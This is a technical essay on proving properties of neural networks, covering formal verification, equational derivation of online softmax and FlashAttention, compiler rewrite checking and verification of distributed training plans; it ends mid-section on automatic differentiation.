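# Proving properties of neural networks: equational reasoning, formal verification and their limits

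## Neural networks as programs, and what a proof about one claims

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeating a few simple mathematical operations. A programmer chooses the operations and their order. The operations contain constants, from a handful to many billions, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the outputs on a collection of examples are close to the right answers. Such programs recognise objects in images, translate text, detect malware and help steer vehicles. Nobody wrote down the rules they follow, so it is hard to predict how one will behave on an untested input.

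Each operation does have an exact definition, though, so it is possible to prove theorems about the whole program. The methods come from two traditions in computer science. In the algebra of programming, people manipulate programs much as they would polynomials, replacing an expression with an equal one until they reach the form they want. In formal verification, people state a property, and software called a verifier tries to prove it or find an input that violates it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both verification and neural networks to Alan Turing, who in 1948 proposed machines that learn and in 1949 proved a small factorial program correct. Turing proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas, and proofs about networks still follow that structure.

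### What a network computes

The basic design, the feed-forward network, alternates two steps. An affine map takes a list of numbers x to Wx + b, where the table W holds the weights and the list b holds the biases, so that output number i is bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. An activation function then acts on the result. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written ρ(x) = max(0, x). It acts on each number separately, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, define a ReLU network as a sequence of affine maps A₁, …, A_L that together compute

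A_L ∘ ρ ∘ A_{L−1} ∘ ρ ∘ … ∘ ρ ∘ A₁,

where ∘ means "after", so the chain runs from right to left. Take the ρ's away and the chain collapses into one affine map, however long it is. With them, the network is piecewise linear: its inputs fall into regions, and on each region it acts as a single affine map, with no jumps at the borders.

A very small network shows all of this:

T(z) = 2ρ(z) − 2ρ(2z − 1), for z between 0 and 1.

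The first affine map sends z to the pair (z, 2z − 1), ρ acts on both numbers, and the last affine map subtracts twice the second result from twice the first. When z is at most ½, the term ρ(2z − 1) is zero and T(z) = 2z. When z is greater than ½, T(z) = 2z − 2(2z − 1) = 2 − 2z. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

Neural networks are easier to reason about than ordinary programs in one respect, because a proof about a network does not have to show that its loops end. Albarghouthi treats networks as graphs without cycles, in which each node performs an operation and passes its result forward. Even a recurrent network, which applies the same layer to each word of a sentence in turn, can be unrolled into such a graph once the length of the sentence is known.

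Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually written together as θ. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets on a small batch of examples B. Backpropagation works from the output back to the input to compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight and bias. An update rule then changes θ to lower the loss. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) writes one step as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ), where Opt is the update rule and sₜ is the information it keeps from earlier steps. A proof about a trained network takes the final θ as given and does not depend on how training produced it.

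Language models add an operation called attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others:

Attn(Q, K, V, M) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V.

Each position contributes a row to Q (its query), K (its key) and V (its value), and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. The mask M can exclude positions, such as later words. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of the values with those weights. Attention multiplies computed quantities by one another and takes exponentials, so a network that contains it is not piecewise linear, and theorems about ReLU networks do not automatically apply to it.

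### One description, several arithmetics

The formula for T fixes the operations and their order, but not the kind of number they act on. George and colleagues make that choice explicit in TorchLean, a library for Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software with a small kernel that checks every step of a proof. TorchLean stores a network once, as a graph, and interprets that graph in several ways. Over the exact real numbers, the graph is the function found in textbooks. Over 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, it is close to the program that a machine executes. Over intervals, it turns a range of inputs into a range that must contain every output. For instance, if x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and the ReLU output max(0, 2x + 1) lies between 0 and 3. Another interpretation replaces the ranges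 with affine bounds, which are linear expressions that bound each value from above and below, usually more tightly than intervals do.

A theorem holds for the reading under which it was proved. Rounding, for example, makes the result of an addition depend on the order of the terms, so two expressions that are equal over the reals can differ on a machine. Applying a theorem to another reading requires a further theorem that links the two. George and colleagues prove one such link between their bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic and the simpler rule "compute exactly, then round". Their proof covers the basic operations, as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined. They have no such proof for the fast code that runs on graphics processors, so they explicitly assume that it agrees with the model.

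### Testing and proof

The claim that T(z) never exceeds 0.99 is false, since T(½) = 1, but it passes tests at a hundred evenly spaced points, 0, 1/99, 2/99 and so on up to 1. The largest value at these points is 98/99, slightly less than 0.99, which occurs at the two points nearest ½. The corrected claim, that T(z) never exceeds 1, can be proved for all of the infinitely many inputs from 0 to 1 with just two cases. T(z) is 2z when z is at most ½ and 2 − 2z when z is greater than ½, and neither expression exceeds 1 in its range.

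Edsger Dijkstra argued in *EWD268*, one of his numbered manuscripts, that a program has far too many possible inputs for sampling to establish that it is correct. Tests can reveal errors but cannot rule them out. He concluded that a proof should depend only on the text of the program.

A real machine can represent only finitely many numbers, so in principle one could test a network on every input. This is practical for T, because there are only about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, and a computer gets through them quickly. It is impractical for the standard images of handwritten digits on which people try out verifiers. Each image has 784 pixels, and even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be around 10²³⁶ possible images.

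### Three kinds of claim

"We proved the network correct" can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate them by what the theorem is about.

Some theorems about a network depend only on its code and hold for any weights. For example, any network with the shape of T, one input and two ReLUs in a single layer, computes a continuous function with at most three straight pieces, whatever its seven constants are. George and colleagues proved the more useful theorem that backpropagation computes the right derivative for any well-formed graph, provided that each elementary operation comes with a correct derivative rule. ReLU needs a side condition because it has no derivative at 0. Theorems of this sort still hold after retraining, but they also hold for random weights, so they cannot be used to distinguish a good network from a useless one.

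An equivalence claim is about two networks, or two pieces of code, and asserts that they compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1).

Both sides return x when it lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise the nearer end of that range. The left side has two layers of ReLUs and the right side has one, so an engineer could replace the left with the right and save a layer. Equivalence guarantees that the replacement behaves like the original, including any faults the original has. It is also a demanding requirement for networks that were trained separately. Albarghouthi considers a large image classifier and a smaller, faster replacement, and thinks it highly unlikely that they agree on every possible input. Most possible images are meaningless noise anyway, and his more practical version requires only that the two predict the same class on images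 close to some chosen set.

Most of the verification literature is about one trained network on a stated set of inputs. It proves that for every input in this set, the output lies in some other stated set, as in "T(z) is at most 1 for every z between 0 and 1." George and colleagues prove more realistic claims of this form about a classifier of handwritten digits, a single affine map that takes 64 numbers from an 8 × 8 image and scores the ten digits. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, a checker written in Lean confirms that no change of up to 0.02 in each of the 64 numbers can alter the answer. These theorems are about one particular set of weights, so they would not apply after another training run. They also cover only small changes to those 318 images, not every digit a person might write.

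Albarghouthi calls it unrealistic to prove outright that a network correctly performs the kind of task people give it, such as recognising digits. A factorial program can be checked against a mathematical definition, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes an image a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network to recognise one. The alternative is to prove specific properties that the network ought to have.

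### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the property fails.

Albarghouthi divides the field along this line into constraint-based and abstraction-based methods. Constraint-based methods translate the network and the negation of the property into a system of logical and arithmetic constraints, then search for a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. Abstraction-based methods represent a whole set of inputs in simplified form and pass it through the network at once. The resulting set may include outputs the network can never produce. If this enlarged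 set satisfies the property, the network does too, but if it does not, the result is inconclusive. For instance, bounding the two terms of T separately gives T(z) ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the true claim T(z) ≤ 1.

In practice, a sound method can fail to prove many true properties. George and colleagues tested several bounding methods on the same thirty queries about digit classifiers. Plain intervals proved none and affine bounds proved six. A stronger program running outside Lean reported proving thirteen, but their system counts these as theorems only after Lean rechecks them. If those thirteen results are correct, the interval method missed at least thirteen true properties even though it was sound.

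Logicians also use the word "complete" in a different sense, calling a set of equations complete when every true equality between the expressions concerned follows from it. The laws of Boolean algebra are complete in this sense because they suffice to turn any formula into any other with the same truth table. The laws that rearrange a single layer of a ReLU network, say by swapping two neurons or by doubling what goes into a neuron and halving what comes out, are incomplete. Zhang and Bölcskei point out that such laws never change the number of layers. They therefore cannot turn ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) into ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), although the two are equal. Completeness of this kind guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that it is short or that there is a way to find it. A complete verifier, by contrast, is a procedure that eventually stops with an answer.

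### Calculating with programs

Equational proofs were developed for ordinary programs. In 1978 the computer scientist John Backus proposed an algebra whose variables stand for programs instead of numbers. Under one of its laws, [f, g] ∘ h = [f ∘ h, g ∘ h], running h once and passing the result to both f and g gives the same pair as running h separately before each. Backus wanted working programmers to be able to write proofs the way they did school algebra, without first studying logic.

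Richard Bird and Lambert Meertens, with other members of an international working group on programming languages, developed the idea into a method over about two decades from the mid 1970s. Gibbons tells the history in *The School of Squiggol*. They aimed to start with a program that is obviously correct but perhaps far too slow, and to transform it into a fast one by steps that preserve its meaning. Meertens first tried this with conventional programs that used loops and assignments, and got stuck on examples like finding the oldest inhabitant of the Netherlands. One program merges all the municipal registers and searches the result, and another finds the oldest person in each municipality and then the oldest among those. The two programs agree if no municipality is empty, but no catalogue of transformations of reasonable size would include the step from one to the other. In the functional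 notation that Bird presented in 1981, the step became a one-line equation, and one could see which smaller laws it depended on. Dijkstra's group at Eindhoven devised its own notation for calculating with sums, maxima and similar operations.

Map fusion is a typical law. The function map f applies f to every element of a list, and the law says that map f ∘ map g = map (f ∘ g):

```
(map f ∘ map g) [x₁, …, xₙ]
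  =   { definition of map, twice }
[f(g(x₁)), …, f(g(xₙ))]
  =   { definitions of ∘ and map }
map (f ∘ g) [x₁, …, xₙ]
```

The left side passes over the list twice and builds an intermediate list, the right side passes over it once, and the results agree for every f, every g and every list. Since a ReLU layer is map ρ, the law applies to networks directly. Two ReLU layers in a row do the work of one:

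```
map ρ ∘ map ρ
  =   { map fusion }
map (ρ ∘ ρ)
  =   { ρ(ρ(x)) = ρ(x), because ρ(x) is never negative }
map ρ
```

Longer derivations can change how a program's running time grows. A classic exercise, which Gibbons also treats in the tutorial *Maximum Segment Sum, Monadically*, is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. Adding up every stretch takes time proportional to the cube of the list's length. The derivation uses the fact that addition distributes over maximum, max(a, b) + c = max(a + c, b + c), and ends in a program that reads the list once. The program keeps a running value a, replaces it with max(0, a + x) for each number x, and returns the largest running value. This update is a ReLU, ρ(a + x). On the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 the running values are 3, 0, 4, 3, 5, so the answer is 5, from the stretch 4, −1, 2. The chain of equations proves that the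 fast and slow programs agree on every list, so there is no need to test one against the other.

Whole networks can be treated the same way. Nguyen and Wu (2022), in *Folding over Neural Networks*, write a network in the functional language Haskell as a nested structure of layers, just as a list is a nested structure of elements. Running the network on an input is then a fold, the general pattern for collapsing a structure to a result one layer at a time. Summing a list is a simple example. Backpropagation is an unfold, which builds a structure from a starting value. Here, the structure it builds is the network with updated weights. One training step is the fold followed by the unfold. The laws that Bird, Meertens and their colleagues collected for folds over lists have general versions for structures like this one, so we can use them to calculate with networks too.

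## Deriving faster network code by equations and checking compiler rewrites

The simplest way to run a fold is to work through the data from one end to the other. This uses a graphics processor inefficiently, because the processor can do thousands of calculations at once but has little fast memory next to its arithmetic units. Cutting the data into blocks, processing them separately and combining the results works better. A few algebraic laws determine when this gives the same answer, and they are enough to derive FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention quickly.

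### Monoids, folds and homomorphisms

A monoid is a set of values with an operation ⊕ that combines any two of them into one. The operation must be associative, meaning that (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c), and the set must contain an identity element e with e ⊕ a = a ⊕ e = a. Numbers form a monoid under addition, with identity 0. They also form one under maximum, if we include −∞ as the identity. Lists form a monoid under concatenation, written ++, with the empty list as the identity.

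Folding a list with a monoid's operation gives x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ, or e if the list is empty. We can leave out the brackets because ⊕ is associative. A left-to-right loop and a thousand processors that each handle a stretch of the list therefore get the same result, even though they bracket the expression differently.

A homomorphism is a function between monoids that respects their operations and identities. For a function h from lists to a monoid with operation ⊕ and identity e, this means h(xs ++ ys) = h(xs) ⊕ h(ys) and h([]) = e. Such a function is determined by its values on single-element lists, so we can always compute it as a map followed by a fold. The sum is a homomorphism because the sum of two joined lists is the sum of their sums. The average is not a homomorphism, because the averages of two lists don't determine the average of the joined list. For example, [2] and [4, 6] have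 averages 2 and 5, as do [2] and [5], but the joined lists have averages 4 and 3.5. We can still compute an average block by block if we keep the sum and count of each block, add both across blocks, and divide once at the end.

The layers of a network fit this pattern too, because composition is associative: (f ∘ g) ∘ h = f ∘ (g ∘ h). We can therefore multiply two neighbouring affine maps into one before the network runs. Nguyen and Wu expressed running a network as a fold over its layers, which mainly gave them a better-organised program. The fold handles moving through the layers, so the programmer only has to write what each kind of layer does, and one description of the network serves for both running and training it. Making the code faster requires further laws about the particular operations inside a layer.

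### Softmax in one pass

Computing softmax directly from its formula can overflow, because exp(89) exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. Programs therefore subtract the maximum score m first and compute exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m). The result is the same, since this divides both the numerator and the denominator by exp(m), and no exponential now exceeds 1. However, finding m requires an extra pass over the data before the pass that adds up the exponentials.

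To do both in one pass, we would like the sum s = Σ exp(x − m) to be a homomorphism. It isn't one on its own. The blocks [0] and [5] both have s = 1, but if we append the score 0 to each, s becomes 2 for the first and about 1.007 for the second. As with the average, we need to carry more information, and here the maximum is enough. Summarise a block xs by the pair (m, s), and a block ys by (m′, s′). The maximum of the joined block is M = max(m, m′), and its sum follows by calculation:

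```
Σ exp(z − M), over all z in xs ++ ys
  =   { split the sum between the two blocks }
Σ exp(x − M) + Σ exp(y − M)
  =   { x − M = (x − m) + (m − M), and likewise for y }
Σ exp((x − m) + (m − M)) + Σ exp((y − m′) + (m′ − M))
  =   { exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b) }
Σ exp(x − m)·exp(m − M) + Σ exp(y − m′)·exp(m′ − M)
  =   { take the common factor out of each sum }
s·exp(m − M) + s′·exp(m′ − M)
```

The last line no longer mentions individual scores, so the two summaries contain everything we need. It gives the rule for merging them:

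(m, s) ⊕ (m′, s′) = (M, s·exp(m − M) + s′·exp(m′ − M)), where M = max(m, m′).

This works because exp is itself a homomorphism from numbers under addition to positive numbers under multiplication.

To see that ⊕ is associative, take three summaries (m₁, s₁), (m₂, s₂) and (m₃, s₃), with overall maximum M. Merge the first two, and let N be the larger of m₁ and m₂. The sum so far is s₁·exp(m₁ − N) + s₂·exp(m₂ − N). Merging with the third multiplies this by exp(N − M), and since exp(m₁ − N)·exp(N − M) = exp(m₁ − M), the intermediate maximum N cancels. The result is

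(M, s₁·exp(m₁ − M) + s₂·exp(m₂ − M) + s₃·exp(m₃ − M)).

Starting with the last two summaries leads to the same expression by the same cancellation.

The identity is (−∞, 0), the summary of an empty block. Merging it with (m, s) leaves the maximum at m and adds 0·exp(−∞) = 0 to the sum. Merging two empty blocks would involve −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined, so we define the result as (−∞, 0). Code needs this special case too, because a mask can exclude every score in a block.

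For example, the scores [1, 3, 2] can be split into the blocks [1, 3] and [2]. The first block has maximum 3 and sum exp(−2) + exp(0) ≈ 1.135, and the second has maximum 2 and sum exp(0) = 1. The merged maximum is 3, and the merged sum is 1.135·exp(0) + 1·exp(−1) ≈ 1.135 + 0.368 = 1.503. Computing directly from [1, 3, 2] gives the same sum, exp(−2) + exp(0) + exp(−1) ≈ 0.135 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.503.

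When the second block is a single score x, its summary is (x, 1), and the merge becomes one step of a loop that updates the maximum, rescales the old sum, and adds exp(x − M). Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein published this loop in 2018 as online softmax.

### From softmax to FlashAttention

Attention uses the softmax weights to average a list of values, so we extend the summary with a weighted sum. For a block of scores xᵢ with values vᵢ, let w = Σ exp(xᵢ − m)·vᵢ. The derivation goes through as before, with each exponential multiplied by its value, and the merge rescales w exactly as it rescales s:

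(m, s, w) ⊕ (m′, s′, w′) = (M, s·exp(m − M) + s′·exp(m′ − M), w·exp(m − M) + w′·exp(m′ − M)).

At the end, w/s is the output of attention for one query. Suppose the scores 1, 3 and 2 belong to the values 10, 20 and 30. The block [1, 3] has w ≈ 0.135·10 + 1·20 = 21.35, and the block [2] has w = 30. The merged total is 21.35 + 30·0.368 ≈ 32.39, and dividing by 1.503 gives 21.55. Averaging the values with their softmax weights, about 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, also gives 21.55.

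This is the core of FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A direct implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, which is about 268 million entries for a text of 16,384 positions. FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes the scores for that block, merges them into the running summary and then discards the scores. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.

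The saving matters because moving data has become the bottleneck. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power of graphics processors grows threefold every two years, while the bandwidth of their main memory grows only 1.6-fold. The paper puts FlashAttention's throughput at six times that of ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular library for writing neural networks.

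Because ⊕ is associative, the blocks can have any lengths, and a program can merge them one after another, in pairs, or in a tree. Swapping the two summaries does not change the result, so the blocks can also arrive in any order. Several machines could each hold part of a long text and send back one summary per query. Each summary contains two numbers and one vector, however long the part is. All these arrangements compute the same function over the real numbers, but rounding can make their results differ slightly on a computer.

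### Putting the derivation into a compiler

Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention by hand, for one form of attention. Researchers keep inventing variants, and each would need its own hand-written version. A compiler could in principle produce these versions automatically by fusion, which combines several operations into one program for the graphics processor, called a kernel. The kernel doesn't have to send intermediate results back to main memory. But the usual fusion rules fail on softmax, because the loop that adds up the exponentials needs the final maximum and so cannot be merged directly with the loop that computes it.

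You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flashlight*, extend PyTorch's compiler so that it can get past this obstacle. They state the online softmax step for any operations that behave like addition and multiplication, together with any function E that turns the one into the other as exp does. The addition must be associative and have an identity and inverses, the multiplication must be associative and have an identity, and multiplication must distribute over addition. In the notation of softmax, their theorem says that after j scores the running sum is

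dⱼ = (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xⱼ))·exp(−mⱼ).

The proof is by induction. Multiplying the previous sum by exp(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) replaces its factor exp(−mⱼ₋₁) with exp(−mⱼ), and the new term exp(xⱼ − mⱼ) already has that factor. After the last score, the formula agrees with the two-pass version. The induction doesn't require mⱼ to be a maximum, so over the real numbers any other running quantity would also work. The maximum only keeps the exponentials within the range the machine can represent. The theorem covers adding one score at a time, whereas merging blocks in parallel relies on the associativity of ⊕.

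Attention computes a softmax between two matrix multiplications. PyTorch's compiler normally uses separate, highly tuned code for these multiplications, which prevents fusion. Flashlight treats each one as an ordinary loop that adds up products. It can then compute the scores inside the loop that uses them, which gives up some parallelism but avoids storing the table of scores.

You et al. compared Flashlight with FlexAttention, an earlier PyTorch tool in which the programmer fills in a template, on two types of Nvidia graphics processor. On variants that modify each score, Flashlight was usually about as fast or faster, with a speedup of up to 1.48 times. On variants that mask out positions, FlexAttention's kernel was always faster because it skips blocks that the mask excludes entirely, although FlexAttention first needs extra time to build a description of the mask. FlashInfer, a library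 of hand-tuned kernels, beat both on every size and variant with one exception. Automatic derivation therefore does not replace expert tuning where hand-tuned kernels already exist.

Flashlight's advantage is in cases that no template covers. On the attention used in AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, its code ran at least five times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler. The time for a full AlphaFold2 prediction fell by only 6 to 9 per cent, because attention is just part of the computation. You et al. also warn that the rewriting preserves meaning over the real numbers but may be inaccurate in floating point for some kernels. The induction justifies the transformation, but the compiler code that carries it out has not been proved correct.

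Equations of this kind show that two programs give the same output, but not which one uses fewer resources. Abbott and Zardini work this out with diagrams in which each axis of an array is a wire, each function is a box, and colours mark the level of memory where an array is stored. An array changes colour when it moves between levels, so the total size of the arrays that change colour is the amount of data transferred. The largest amount of data in any one column of the diagram is a lower bound on the fast memory required.

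Their simplest optimisation takes an operation that acts on each row of an array independently and splits the rows into groups. Suppose there are a rows, each with x input numbers and y output numbers, and every row also needs the same w shared input numbers. If each processor handles a group of g rows, the total transferred is ax + ay + aw/g numbers, because every group has to load the shared input again. With 1,000 rows, x = y = 64 and w = 10,000, this is 1,128,000 numbers for groups of 10 rows and 228,000 for groups of 100. The best group size is therefore the largest that fits in fast memory.

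A function can also process an axis as a stream if there is an accumulator that takes the result so far and a new batch of data and returns the updated result. Every homomorphism has such an accumulator, which summarises the new batch and merges the summary with the result so far. Some functions whose blocks cannot be summarised independently can also be streamed. Abbott and Zardini prove that composing a function with others, or applying it across further axes, keeps an axis streamable as long as that axis stays intact. They can therefore derive the streaming form of matrix multiplication from that of a single dot product, and the streaming form of attention from a small streamable core, by relabelling a diagram.

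### Checking rewrites that someone else wrote

Most optimisation relies on large collections of rewrite rules that engineers have added to compilers over the years, rather than on derivations. A wrong rule silently changes what a network computes. XLA, a compiler for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, has hundreds of rules in its algebraic simplifier. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that XLA's developers rely on unit tests and restrict rules that they find hard to reason about.

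The rules act on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes. The number of axes is the rank, so a list has rank 1 and a table has rank 2. A rule should hold for every rank and size, and checking a few cases can mislead. Arora and colleagues compare two ways of shortening a tensor. One keeps the first half along each axis, and the other keeps every second element. Both then write zeros wherever all the indices, counted from 0, are at least 1. The list [5, 6, 7, 8] becomes [5, 6] the first way and [5, 7] the second, and writing the zeros turns both into [5, 0]. The two methods agree on every list because the zeros replace everything except the first element. In a table, however, the whole top row is kept because its row index is 0. If the top row is 5, 6, 7, 8, one result starts with 5, 6 and the other with 5, 7, so a rule equating the two methods is false at rank 2.

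TensorRight proves rules for all ranks and sizes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that none exist. Unlimited sizes are easier to handle than unlimited ranks. The solver can work with arbitrary whole numbers and treat a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, so one query covers every size at a given rank.

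For unlimited ranks, Arora and colleagues show that a large counterexample can always be shrunk. Suppose a rule fails for some tensor with many axes, at some position where the two sides differ. We try to delete an axis and still have a counterexample, which works if every comparison in the two formulas keeps its outcome. A typical condition is "this position lies beyond the padding", which is true only if it is true along every axis. If it is true, it stays true after a deletion. If it is false, we must keep one axis along which it fails. Similarly, if the formulas read the same tensor at two different positions, we must keep one axis along which these positions differ. With c conditions and r distinct reads of one tensor, this means keeping at most

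c + r(r − 1)/2

axes. Any counterexample with more axes than that shrinks to one with exactly that many (or one, if the formula gives zero). So if the rule holds at every rank up to the bound, it holds at every rank. Where a rule treats some axes differently from others, each group of axes has its own bound, and TensorRight checks every combination of ranks within the bounds.

Under one padding rule, adding p zeros at the start of each axis and then q more is the same as adding p + q at once. To find the value at position i, the two-step version checks whether i ≥ q and then whether i − q ≥ p, while the one-step version checks whether i ≥ p + q. The conditions i − q ≥ p and i ≥ p + q are equivalent, so there are two distinct conditions. Both versions read the original tensor at the single position i − p − q. The bound is therefore 2 + 0 = 2, and proving the rule for lists and tables proves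 it for tensors of every rank.

Arora and colleagues applied this to all 175 rules in XLA's simplifier. They could express 121 of them and prove 115 for every rank and size. Of those proofs, 108 took less than a second, and the slowest took about 23 seconds. For 110 rules, a single bounded check was enough. Of two earlier automatic systems, TASO could express only 14 of the rules and PET only 18, and neither could prove them for unlimited ranks and sizes.

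Of the 115 proofs, the 17 that involve reductions, such as summing along an axis, needed human help. For 13 of these, a person supplied a hint about which terms on the two sides correspond. For the other four, a person completed part of the argument. The system cannot express the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, including those that reshape a tensor. It also treats numbers as exact, so its proofs do not cover rounding errors.

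A prover can also let a compiler apply a rewrite in more cases. One XLA rule merges a padding step into the convolution that follows it. A convolution slides a small window of weights across its input, and it can do some padding itself. The rule applies only when there is no padding between the elements of the input. A comment in XLA's source code says of the general case that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues used TensorRight to prove a version without the restriction. When the convolution spreads its input out by a factor k, the correct rule multiplies the earlier padding by k before adding it to the convolution's own.

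### Proving that a parallel plan computes the original model

The largest networks do not fit on one processor, so engineers spread each training step over thousands of them. The basic law they use is another homomorphism, that the dot product of two long lists is the sum of the dot products of their corresponding parts. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), one processor can compute 1·3 = 3 and another 2·4 = 8, and the sum is 3 + 8 = 11. If the program omits this final addition, called an all-reduce, it does not crash, but each processor continues with a plausible but wrong number.

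Such mistakes are common. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, searched the commit logs and issue trackers of three training systems and found between 25 and 28 bugs specific to parallel execution in each. In one of them, Megatron-LM, a loss-scaling bug took months of discussion to locate. Testing does not catch these bugs reliably, because splitting up a sum changes its rounding and so even a correct parallel run differs slightly from the original. Small errors are hard to distinguish from these rounding differences, and for the largest models there is no single-processor run to compare with.

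TrainVerify compares two graphs of operations. The first is the model as its developers defined it for a single imaginary device. The second is the plan for running a complete training step across many devices, including backpropagation and the weight update. The plan is correct if, for every input, each tensor in the original graph equals the combination of its parts in the plan. Depending on how the plan splits the tensor, combining the parts means joining them end to end, adding them up, or, if they are copies, taking any one of them.

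Lu and colleagues illustrate this with four processors. One pair handles half of the training examples, and the other pair handles the rest. The processors in each pair split a matrix multiplication and must add their partial results. The equations fail if the program omits this addition. They also fail if it adds the results of all four processors, because that mixes numbers from different examples.

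To make the proof manageable, TrainVerify cuts the graphs into stages, proves each stage separately and chains the results. It also replaces large tensors with small ones of the same structure, relying on an argument that the result still holds at full size. Lu and colleagues verified training plans for Llama 3 with up to 405 billion parameters and for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The largest models needed up to half a day to verify, while smaller ones finished within minutes or a few hours. Each proof covers one plan, uses exact arithmetic and assumes that the kernels, communication libraries and hardware carry out the plan correctly.

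*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is too cumbersome for everyday use, because the solver needs careful handling and can take days on very large models, and because many production systems discard the record of which part came from which tensor. The paper's tool, Scalify, automates the older method of rewriting one expression into another. It uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Applying a rule adds a new expression to a group without deleting the old one, so an early simplification can't hide a later one. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, a chain of equalities connects them.

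Scalify checks a model layer by layer and reuses its results when layers repeat, as they do throughout a language model. Zulkifli and colleagues report that it verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters within minutes on an ordinary machine. It detected and located 17 of the 19 known bugs they reproduced and found five previously unknown ones in two of Amazon's frameworks.

One bug in an Amazon framework shows why such errors are hard to spot. The attention output for several texts was in one list, ordered by position: the first word of text A, the first word of text B, the second word of A, and so on. The code read the list as if all of text A came first. With two texts of three words each, it should have separated a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ into a₁ a₂ a₃ and b₁ b₂ b₃, but it produced a₁ b₁ a₂ and b₂ a₃ b₃. The program raised no error because the results still had the right shapes.

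Scalify splits the model into pieces, and it may fail to verify a correct graph if the chain of equalities crosses a boundary between them. A positive answer is reliable as long as Scalify's rewrite rules are true, which is the kind of claim TensorRight proves. A bug in a kernel beneath the graph, or one present in both graphs, would still go undetected, so Zulkifli and colleagues overstate the result when they write that a positive answer eliminates the possibility of software bugs.

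The same problem arises when two teams implement a model independently. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares the reference versions of language models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the faster versions in vLLM, a system for serving models to users. The two differ too much for a fixed list of rules, so the paper's tool, Emerge, runs both versions, finds places where the numbers match and generates candidate equations that would explain the matches. In GPT-2, for example, one version cuts a tensor into pieces of length 512 and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. An SMT solver proves that these agree when the tensor has length 3 × 512.

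Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs, as well as 8 new ones that developers later confirmed. But its positive verdicts are weaker than a proof. vLLM computes attention in a single kernel whose internals a solver cannot analyse, so Emerge only tests the corresponding equation on random inputs. Dijkstra's objection to sampling applies even if only one equation in the chain is tested this way. *TTrace* (2025) relies on execution throughout, comparing a run of the distributed program with a run of a trusted reference. This is still better than the common practice of watching the loss curve, which *TTrace* describes as inefficient and ineffective for finding silent bugs.

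Some faults depend on timing, so comparing graphs cannot reveal them. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) gives the example of training processes that each add 1 to a shared counter once their loss is low enough, while a coordinator reads the counter to decide when to stop. If two processes read the value 5 before either has written, both write 6, so one addition is lost and training may never stop. The proposed tool uses a language model to rank the riskiest orderings and a search procedure to find inputs that trigger the fault. Failing to find a bug this way does not prove that the program has none.

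A verified plan also reproduces any fault in the program it is compared with. TrainVerify compares the plan with the single-device model, whose correctness Lu and colleagues leave to be checked by mathematical scrutiny and experiment. Even a correct model definition can produce a bad network if the training data are poor. Similarly, the one-pass softmax is exact for every list of scores, even one that gives most of the weight to an irrelevant word.

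## Properties that hold for every setting of the weights

Software generates the code for backpropagation from the network's own code. The generated code has to be correct for any weights, so a useful theorem about it cannot depend on them. Neither can a theorem about an architecture, such as the theorem that a layer treats its inputs the same way regardless of their order. People can prove both kinds of theorem before training starts.

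### Derivatives that compose

In school calculus, the derivative of a function at a point is a number, the slope. A function with many inputs and outputs has a slope for every pair of them, and the formulas soon become unwieldy. Elliott (2018), in *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, starts instead from a definition that works for any number of inputs and outputs. The derivative of f at x is the linear map Df(x) that best approximates f near x:

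f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Df(x)(v),

where the error shrinks faster than v does. A linear map is a function that respects addition and scaling, and a matrix is one way to store it. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the derivative is the map v ↦ 6v. Since (3 + v)² = 9 + 6v + v², the error is v².

With this definition, there is a single chain rule:

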